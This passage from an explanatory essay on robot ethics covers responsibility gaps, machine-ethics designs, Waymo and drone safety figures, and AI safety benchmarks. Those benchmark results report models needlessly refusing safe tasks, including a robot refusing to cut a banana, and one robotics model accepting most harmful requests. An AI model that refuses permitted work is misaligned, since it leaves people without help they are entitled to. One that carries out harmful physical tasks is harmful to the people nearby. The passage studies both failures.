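Part of the disagreement is about facts. An independent board could investigate robot injuries, as others investigate plane crashes, and record how often nobody had been careless. If careful investigators nearly always found someone who should have known better, the gap that Matthias describes would be rare, and Königs would be right to worry little about it. A large share of injuries with no such person would support Matthias, provided that the investigators had full access to the training records and could recognise when an engineer was at fault but shielded from blame.

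Researchers could also test the claims about behaviour. They could give engineers the same design task, tell only some of them that a named person would have to answer for any injury, and see whether that group tests more thoroughly. They could examine Danaher's prediction by asking people whose relatives had been injured by robots whether they still wanted someone punished after receiving compensation, an apology and a proper explanation. If most did not, the retribution gap would pose much less danger to care assistants.

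Experiments cannot settle whether the manager whose robot broke a hip deserves more blame than the 999 who took the same risk and were lucky, or whether a war is unjust when nobody can be blamed for a particular death. Philosophers disagreed about moral luck long before learning robots existed. People will find very few gaps in responsibility if they think blame should follow the risk a person took, but will keep finding them if they think it should match the harm.

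## Whether moral judgement can be built into a robot

If nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning robots do, it would help to have robots that do less of it. Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems whose choices follow moral rules or values. Müller contrasts this field, in which the AI system is a subject that has to act ethically itself, with debates that treat AI systems as objects that people make and use.

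Engineers have tried writing prohibitions into the software, having the robot simulate the consequences of its actions, training it on people's moral preferences, and giving a language model a set of written principles.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, who expects robots to avoid crimes that soldiers commit out of fear or anger, designed the best-known system of explicit prohibitions. His ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to limit the speed of a steam engine. It works as follows:

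1. The control software proposes an attack on a target.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It checks these statements against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the mission's orders. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether at least one order requires an attack on a target of this kind. If none does, it blocks the attack.
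5. It estimates the civilian harm from different weapons and release points, and blocks the attack if it finds no option whose harm is acceptable given the target's importance.

In one simulated test, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because cemeteries count as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. Attacking the convoy is not prohibited and the orders require it, so the governor searches for a place to drop a 500-pound bomb. It finds one that leaves both buildings standing but may kill the people in the taxi.

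The taxi shows how much of the moral judgement was the programmers' own. The program tries the most effective weapon first and accepts it if the expected harm is within a preset limit. In the invented figures for the test, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can kill civilians within 2,000 feet. A missile has only a 20% chance, but endangers civilians within 20 feet. The aircraft carries four missiles, and if their chances are independent, firing all four would succeed with a probability of

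1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

Some officers would try the missiles first, and others would let such an unimportant convoy go. The governor cannot weigh a lower chance of success against the safety of the people in the taxi, because the order of its search already determines that choice.

Arkin and his colleagues assumed that other software would eventually recognise targets accurately. If that software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the robot can kill the farmer even if every later step works perfectly.

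Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback about whether the US defence department would use the design. In an interview with Robohub, he said his group had also developed a version for health care. Explicit rules may suit a hospital better than a battlefield, because staff can agree on many rules in advance and correct the robot when a rule works badly.

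### Winfield's robot and the hole

A robot can also predict the consequences of its actions, without relying on a list of forbidden ones. Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a small wheeled robot that does this and described it in their 2014 paper *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Other robots represented people, and a marked area of the floor represented a hole.

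About twice a second, the robot simulated a range of moves and predicted where it and the others would end up. It scored each outcome for danger, gave the others' safety priority over its own, and made the best-scoring move. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot moved into its path and diverted it.

The experimenters then sent two towards the hole at once. In 14 of 33 trials, the robot saved neither. It started towards one, recalculated, turned towards the other, and ran out of time. It had no memory of its previous choice, so when both were in similar danger, a slight change in their positions could reverse its decision.

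The dithering was mainly an engineering failure, because a rule to stay with the first choice would have prevented much of it. The choice of whom to save would then be arbitrary, but a lifeguard must also choose arbitrarily between two swimmers in equal trouble.

A more serious limitation is that the robot can take account only of what is in its simulation. Winfield's simulation contained positions, movements and a hole. A care robot that could predict falls but had no information about what people want would stop an old man from going for walks because he might fall. Its designers could add a value for his freedom, but they would have to decide how much risk of a broken hip to accept in exchange for it.

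*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) combines prediction with written prohibitions. A trained network predicts how a robot's next action would change its surroundings, and a program checks the prediction against symbolic legal rules and can block an illegal action before the robot carries it out. Operators can add rules while the robot is running. The system is more flexible than Arkin's governor, but its legal check still relies on facts from a trained network, which may get them wrong.

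### Forty million choices about whom to spare

If designers do not want to set these values themselves, they can ask the public. The Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked them which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in *Nature* in 2018.

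Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of higher status, and they spared dogs slightly more often than criminals. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in Europe or Latin America.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned such answers into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to learn a model of each person's preferences, then combined these into a model of the whole population. For each new dilemma, the system predicts how people would vote and chooses the winning option.

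The visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so the system would overrepresent their views. Better sampling could correct this, but the questions were also flawed, because visitors had to choose between two groups and could not ask the car to ignore age or status. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it. Some of the preferences in the survey may therefore exist only because the website forced people to choose.

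Even an accurate survey would show only what people prefer. A system that learned those preferences perfectly would value an executive's life above a homeless man's, and the popularity of that preference would not justify running over the homeless man.

### Germany's refusal to rank victims

In June 2017, more than a year before the survey results appeared, a German government commission rejected this kind of ranking. The commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, issued 20 rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules forbid distinguishing between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting one victim against another.

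The reason is the German constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which gives every life equal worth. In 2006 the Constitutional Court used it to strike down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have treated the passengers as mere objects in order to save others. A car that picked out an old woman to hit because she had fewer years left would make a similar calculation.

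The commission allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. This seems to conflict with its ban on offsetting victims, since saving two people by sacrificing one is a kind of offsetting. One way to reconcile them is to consider when the decision is made. When engineers program all cars to brake in a way that injures fewer people, nobody yet knows who will benefit, and everyone's risk can fall, whereas a car that compares two particular pedestrians has already identified the person it will sacrifice. The commission also held that designers cannot standardise genuine dilemmas, or program responses to them that are beyond ethical question.

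Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving bans weighing personal characteristics. A car that followed the preference of Moral Machine respondents for sparing the young would therefore break German law. Leaving age out of the car's instructions is not enough, because a trained network can pick it up from height or gait. Testers would have to simulate the same emergency many times, changing only the pedestrian's age, and see whether the car's path changed.

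### Constitutions for robots

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots bound by three laws, in order of priority: they must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves. In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build these laws into a machine because the laws were in English, and asked "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that language models have largely removed that obstacle.

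Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a written constitution to check a robot's instructions. A model that takes images and text receives the constitution, a picture of the scene, a description of the robot's job and a proposed instruction, such as leaving the kitchen with the stove on. The model outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution, and the robot can refuse an instruction that does.

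Models also write most of the rules. One is given an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera and suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot. An image generator adds the child to the picture. The model then proposes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would exclude the bad ones. A program merges the rules from many scenes and drops those that overlap or conflict. It can also search for a case where a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule, and repeat. For example, Asimov's first law would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the program changes it to require the robot to minimise harm.

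The ASIMOV benchmark measures how often the model's verdict on an instruction matches that of human raters. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% |
| Two-line "Good Person" constitution, amended once | 929 | 88.8% |
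| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% |

The best published score, 84.3%, is lower than some of these because it averages the 87.7% for the longest constitution with 80.9% from a test in which the model was told to reverse its ideas of good and bad. In ordinary use, the longest constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points over no constitution. Even that comparison is not quite fair, because without a constitution the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. Sermanet and colleagues also compared 339 constitutions, and the best of so many probably scored well partly by luck.

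The two-line constitution did slightly better than one of 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. A model that already has reasonable values seems to need little more than a reminder to use them. Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions partly because people can read and edit them. A factory, for example, could add a rule that the robot must freeze when anyone approaches, which would be useless in a hospital. Short constitutions have this advantage, but hardly anyone will review one as long as a novel.

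In a live demonstration over a video call, the system correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because it classed bananas as fragile, and to cutting an egg, because its rules protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana objection as a failure of common sense and the egg objection as a moral question on which people disagree. They accept that no constitution can cover every case.

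### One acceptance is enough to fail

A high average score can hide a serious mistake. A robot could respond correctly to 99 requests and then obey an instruction to take away a disabled man's wheelchair. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues therefore judged language models as engineers judge a critical aircraft part. They considered a model unsafe for a general-purpose robot if it accepted even one harmful task.

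The test covered 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and removing people's mobility aids, and every model failed. A model had to reject all 31 to pass, so one that independently rejected each task with a probability of 98% would pass only 0.98³¹, or about 53%, of the time. That standard is reasonable for a task like taking away someone's wheelchair. But the test treats refusing an acceptable task as safe, so a robot that refused everything would pass.

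Azeem and colleagues also tested whether personal characteristics affected the models' choices. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had to choose someone to cook dinner. With one exception, it preferred a person described as "normal" or able-bodied to a person with a disability, even where the disability would not affect cooking. Both models in this part of the study are now very old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful for checking whether a robot treats people differently when only one irrelevant fact about them changes.

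*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examines how a social robot should share its attention when several people want it at once. Such choices will be far more common than those facing a self-driving car with failed brakes. In a care home, for example, the resident who speaks up most confidently could easily get more help than the one who needs it most.

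### Knowing about a danger and dealing with it

Newer tests show that AI models are better at recognising a danger in a written description than at judging how an action would affect it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, with scenarios based on American hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. On average, the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios, but the best model scored only 74% when asked how a proposed action would change the risk.

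The models did worse when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. For example, a model might have to point to the objects that a robot could safely pick up, given a stated lifting limit of 20 kilograms. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the stated limits. Smaller, faster models also generally did worse than large ones, which matters because a robot often has to act before a large model can respond.

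*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, from a benchmark of 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of images. In each task, the model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also recover from a mistake by itself or call a person. An answer counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next step.

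| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, single images | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| Fully correct, sequences | 61.5% | 57.2% |
| Went ahead with a harmful request, single images | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Restricted a safe task needlessly, single images | 49.2% | 41.7% |

These two models, among the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, almost never agreed to a plainly harmful request. Their most common fault was needless restriction of safe tasks, much like the system that would not cut the banana, and it affected nearly half of those tasks. Models developed specifically for robots could be much more dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter version of RoboBrain 2.0 went ahead with 83.5% of the harmful requests in the sequences.

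Ambiguous questions alone do not explain the low scores. When three other experts labelled a sample of the tasks, their majority choice of response matched the reference answer for 94.0% of the single images. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response for 72.6%. The images came from AI-generated videos and another model marked the answers, so the results do not measure how often a real robot would hurt someone.

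In sequences that called for precautions, even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the risk and chose the right response, its proposed handling was inadequate in 27.1% of cases. For example, a robot might recognise that a knife is dangerous to hand over and decide to take care, but still hold it by the wrong end.

After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, it stopped accepting harmful requests in the sequences, but the share of safe tasks it needlessly restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. A nursing home would probably switch off a robot that kept calling for help with safe tasks, such as carrying a tray of cups.

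### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The refusal to cut a banana is a small instance of an old philosophical argument. John McDowell made the best-known modern version in his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason*, drawing on Aristotle. Applied to robots, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral rules have exceptions, and nobody can list in advance every fact that might create one.
2. However carefully someone writes a code of conduct, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically is clearly wrong.
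3. A person with good judgement recognises these cases without relying on a further rule, which would have exceptions of its own.
4. So no set of rules can replace moral judgement.
5. A computer can only follow rules.
6. So a computer cannot have moral judgement.

The first four steps are a strong objection to Arkin's governor. A programmer can add a prohibition for every mistake discovered, but too late to help that mistake's victims. Repeated amendment did not fix Asimov's laws either, since agreement with the raters was lower after ten rounds than before.

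Wood and Rebera add that if people could codify their ability to respond to a situation, someone would probably already have programmed it into a machine. This is not very convincing, because for decades nobody could write adequate rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, and then trained networks learned to do it from examples.

The same development weakens the fifth step. A trained network performs fixed arithmetic, so in one sense it follows rules, but nobody wrote those rules or could state them as moral principles. In that sense a human brain may also follow rules, those of physics. McDowell's argument is about principles that a person could write down and apply mechanically, so it does not show that a machine could not learn good judgement from many examples, much as Aristotle thought young people acquire it through practice.

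Part of the objection still holds, however. A network learns its trainers' prejudices along with their answers. It also needs to apply what it has learned to new cases as a good judge would. Wood and Rebera doubt that it can, because nobody can train a targeting system on every fact that might count against killing someone. Nobody teaches soldiers every such fact either, but those in Walzer's book who held their fire when they saw an enemy bathing knew without training what it is like to be cold and defenceless. A network might learn to hold fire in such a case from other examples of mercy, or it might classify the bather only as a man of military age near a rifle.

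The argument is therefore a reason to test whether machines can generalise in this way, using cases unlike their training examples, rather than a proof that they cannot judge. Wood and Rebera would rather rely on the character and judgement of the people who decide when to use an opaque system. That is sensible advice for a commander today, but it does not help once the machine is out of contact.

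### The case against artificial moral agents

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examine the reasons researchers give for building robots capable of moral reasoning and find none of them good enough. They argue that nobody should develop such robots for sale until someone offers a better reason.

One common reason given for building moral robots is that robots will inevitably work in places where moral questions arise. But a hospital lift carries dying patients, and nobody thinks it needs moral judgement. Another reason is that moral robots would do less harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that preventing harm is a matter of safety. Stopping when a child comes near makes a lawnmower safer but does not make it moral. They also reject the claim that machines could reason about morality better than people, because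 it assumes a standard of correct moral reasoning that people do not agree on.

Their distinction between safety and ethics is useful for interpreting much of the evidence from language models. Judging whether a box is too heavy for a gripper is a safety problem, even though it appears in a benchmark named after Asimov. Success on such questions would not show that a robot could decide how to treat someone who wants to take a risk.

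Several researchers, including Winfield, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. Two of them, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson, had programmed the strongest counterexample, a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot must decide whether to accept this, ask again later or tell a doctor. Accepting the refusal may harm her, but reporting it may override a choice she was entitled to make, so the robot has no entirely safe default. It weighs the harm, the benefit and her freedom to choose, using a principle that a program derived from cases on which ethicists agreed.

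Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that her doctor should set a time limit for each drug, after which the robot calls a nurse, so the robot would only have to track the time. This would work for most refusals. But suppose the patient says that she has just vomited, or that her son told her the dose was wrong. The robot should then call the nurse at once, which requires it to recognise that the situation has changed in a way that matters. So a robot that leaves moral decisions to people may still need some sensitivity to moral considerations.

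In *Making moral machines*, Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan think the debate should be about which kinds of artificial moral agent are appropriate, in which settings and for which purposes. This seems right, because a robot that notices when to call a nurse is much easier to defend than one that decides whether to force medicine on a patient, although both need some of the same abilities.

### Behaving well and judging well

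A robot behaves well if it does what a decent and competent person would do in its place. It judges well if its choices depend on the considerations that ought to matter. A robot can behave well without judging well. Winfield's robot saved a single "person" with no idea why being saved is good, and he compared it to a zombie. The reverse happens when a model identifies a risk correctly but then proposes the wrong next step.

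A model's answers to written moral questions are a poor guide to its behaviour. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 older models on moral choices from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player controls androids. The models saw screenshots and dialogue and chose the android's actions. Nine of the 12 chose significantly differently in these scenes than in text-only versions of the same dilemmas.

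Li and colleagues also found that nearly all of the 12 models would sacrifice an android to save a human, but seven usually refused to kill an android in return for information needed to protect people. GPT-4.1 put human interests first in every trial of the first case but in only 5.1% of trials of the second. Li and colleagues regard this as inconsistent, though it might instead reflect a distinction many people make between letting someone die in an emergency and shooting them to get something. The results alone don't show which explanation is correct.

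To test behaviour, researchers need a physical robot and staged situations that its developers have not seen. They could use dummies for the people at risk, send a human worker through the same situations, and compare the number of injuries and the amount of work done. Counting completed work would stop a robot from passing by doing nothing. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software for running physical tests and evaluates six robot control systems based on leading language models.

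Researchers could test a robot's moral judgement with pairs of scenes that differ in one fact. Suppose someone tells a robot to take away a chair. In one scene an old man is about to sit on it, and in the other he is walking away. The robot should wait in the first and obey in the second. In another pair, the man is about to sit down in both scenes but his age or nationality differs, which should not change what the robot does. A robot that always refuses would be right in half the scenes in pairs like the first, but would get none of those pairs completely right. Researchers could then use facts that were rare or absent in training to see whether the robot had learned what matters or only what usually accompanies it.

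Good results would not satisfy philosophers who think a machine cannot act for reasons. They might be enough for a nursing home, where staff can rehearse most situations beforehand and a robot in doubt can stop and call someone. A weapon searching a village may meet unrehearsed situations and have nobody to call, so its users would have to rely on its judgement. The strongest models still choose the wrong kind of response to more than a quarter of household and workplace scenes, which is a poor basis for trusting one to make judgements in such situations.

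## How safe and accurate autonomous robots have proved

To find out how often a robot hurts someone during real use, researchers have to count the harm, measure how much work the robot did, and compare the result with that for people doing the same job. Scores on staged scenes do not provide this information. Researchers can now make the comparison for driverless taxis in a few American cities, but outsiders cannot make it for autonomous weapons because armies do not publish the figures.

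### What 270 million miles without a death would prove

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a small fleet can go for years without one by luck. About 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it drives *m* million miles without a death is

e^(−1.1 × *m* ÷ 100).

Anyone who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer needs this chance to be no more than 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, the fleet must drive

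*m* = 3 × 100 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 270 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's estimate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, based on a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale.

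Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 23% chance of driving 270 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need about 430 million miles to show that it was safer than human drivers. A fleet that was only 20% safer would need nearly five billion miles, and about 43 people would die over that distance.

Waymo's cars had passed 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, but this does not settle the matter. The calculation assumes that nobody died, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The human rate of 1.1 also covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo also changed its software over the several years it took to drive those miles. At the four million miles a week it reported in February, a single version would have to run unchanged for more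 than 15 months to cover the same distance.

Researchers therefore rely mostly on crashes that cause injury or damage, which are common enough to give results sooner. They have to assume that a car with fewer of these crashes will also kill fewer people. This is likely, but a car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions at junctions and still handle a rare high-speed emergency badly.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

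The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. American companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 159 of 736 incidents met or possibly met that standard, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

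Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues compared them with police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas, where human drivers covered some 222 billion miles. A ratio of 1 in the table would mean that Waymo's cars crashed as often per mile as human drivers did.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
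|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle ran into the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result is strong, because even at the top of its interval, Waymo has 60% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. That is far more than the 20% advantage used in the earlier calculation about the harm of delay. The rows for pedestrians and cyclists show very little, because a count of one or three crashes could easily be due to chance. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly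 higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

Nobody died in the crashes that Waymo and the other companies reported for those years. But human drivers in the same cities would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than them would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo's own studies cover more miles. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists than human drivers would have had. The company has since extended the comparison to 220.6 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to March 2026. It counted 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 94% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Its cars had 6 crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 81, and 9 with injured cyclists, compared with 56. These larger counts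 make it much more likely that the cars are safer for people outside them, although the figures come from Waymo itself.

IIHS and Waymo estimate that Waymo's cars have 81% and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different human baselines. IIHS's is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 3.91. In San Francisco the figures are 1.27 and 7.25. Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. IIHS does neither, but it also counts fewer of Waymo's crashes as involving an injury, so the percentage reductions are roughly the same. Waymo's weighting by place is sensible, because nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, so IIHS was largely comparing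 different streets.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence, and they do not depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving the newest cars, which often brake by themselves in an emergency. So Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

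The human average in all of these comparisons includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right baseline for asking whether the cars improve on present traffic, but beating it does not show that they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues state that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a car "safe". Analysts also caution that the cars use only city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

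### Empty cars and rear-end collisions

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone.

Empty driving also matters for anyone who wants to know what happens when a taxi replaces a private car. Since 47.9% of Waymo's Californian miles are empty, carrying someone for one mile takes about 1.92 miles of driving, so the crash rate for each mile with a passenger is

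0.32 × 1.92 ≈ 0.61

of the human rate per mile. The reduction falls from 68% to about 39%. This combines figures from different years and places, so it is only a rough guide, and taxis with human drivers also travel empty. But a city that hopes to reduce crashes by replacing private cars should probably expect something nearer the smaller figure.

Jang used federal reports from every operator to compare how often driverless cars rear-end other vehicles with how often they are rear-ended. In the more serious crashes, they rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, with a 95% interval of 5 to 23. For human drivers in general the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. The low ratio would be less impressive if driverless cars provoked these collisions by braking sharply. IIHS found that other drivers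 ran into Waymo's cars somewhat less often per mile than into each other, which counts against that explanation, although the interval just includes no difference.

Both studies depend on reports written by the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle, but when Jang had a language model read the companies' descriptions, it recognised this in only 7 of them. Jang therefore relied on the contact points. The descriptions are a poor basis for deciding whose driving was at fault, even though the companies may not intend to mislead anyone.

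The evidence that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers covers only Waymo, because crash rates for other operators are unknown. American companies must report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and 10 for Zoox, including crashes with a person supervising the car. Neither company published the mileage needed to interpret these numbers.

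### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating in October 2025. Waymo updated its software by 17 November. In December it formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which in this case meant changing their software.

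Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported 23 school bus violations in Austin during that school year, some of them after the recall, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, one car in Austin stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

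Crash rates would not have shown these failures to stop for school buses, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone simply adds to the miles driven without a crash. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that no incident had involved a collision when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, opened its own inquiry in January.

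Human drivers also pass school buses. The NTSB said that six vehicles, including a Waymo car, passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car had first stopped and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals, and an assistant in Michigan wrongly replied that it did not, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and that the company was confident they did so more safely than people. That may be true, but checking it would require the number of violations per encounter for both Waymo cars and human drivers, ideally at the same stops.

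A driver who ignores school bus stop arms endangers the children on one route, but thousands of cars may share a software fault and repeat it in every city until somebody corrects it. A fleet can also fail all at once. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic because a power cut had put out the traffic lights. A fleet can have a good average safety record over millions of ordinary miles and still be unprepared for such an event.

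The collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 is counted in the statistics as one crash with minor injuries. NTSB investigators found that she had got out of a queuing car and crossed quickly between it and the car in front. Federal regulators said that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The average does not indicate whether the vehicle's speed of 17 miles an hour was too fast in those conditions.

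### What is known about drones that guide themselves

The best public figures on battlefield accuracy concern Ukrainian drones that finish an attack by themselves after a person has marked the target. These figures come largely from people who make or use the drones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises the CSIS report, small attack drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time under manual control and 70–80% of the time with automatic guidance in the final stage. With that guidance, one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine.

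Some improvement is plausible, because the guidance keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link. But the figures come from interviews rather than a trial that compared the two methods against similar targets on the same days. Units may save the better drones for easier attacks, and manufacturers have a financial interest in reporting good results.

A Ukrainian trial in 2026 gives somewhat better evidence. Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, and the defence ministry tested guidance modules from seven companies. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed. This confirms that the technology works under test conditions, but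 three attempts are too few to establish a hit rate, since a module that hit its target only half the time would have an even chance of passing.

A hit rate also does not measure whether the target was the right one. If the operator marks a farmer's lorry by mistake and the drone destroys it, the strike still counts as a hit.

Correct identification matters more when a drone searches for its own targets. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites experts who say that Ukraine's Hornet drones can find and track targets once launched towards an area, and that accuracy has improved, though they give no figures. But UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes the same drone as linked by satellite to an operator, with software that keeps following the chosen target if the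 connection fails. A former drone operator quoted there said that people were still heavily involved in every system in use. CSIS likewise found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. While accounts differ on whether a person chose the targets, outsiders can hardly work out how often the software chose wrongly.

The software can recognise vehicles and infantry at about a kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres earlier, according to CSIS, but this range does not show how often it identifies them correctly. CSIS gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones by their sound, but there appears to be no public equivalent for software that tells soldiers from civilians. One Ukrainian expert warned, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone dangerous to its own side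 or to civilians, but he did not say how often this happens. Mistaken attacks are more likely to become public when the victims are allies, as when American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean half the targets are civilians

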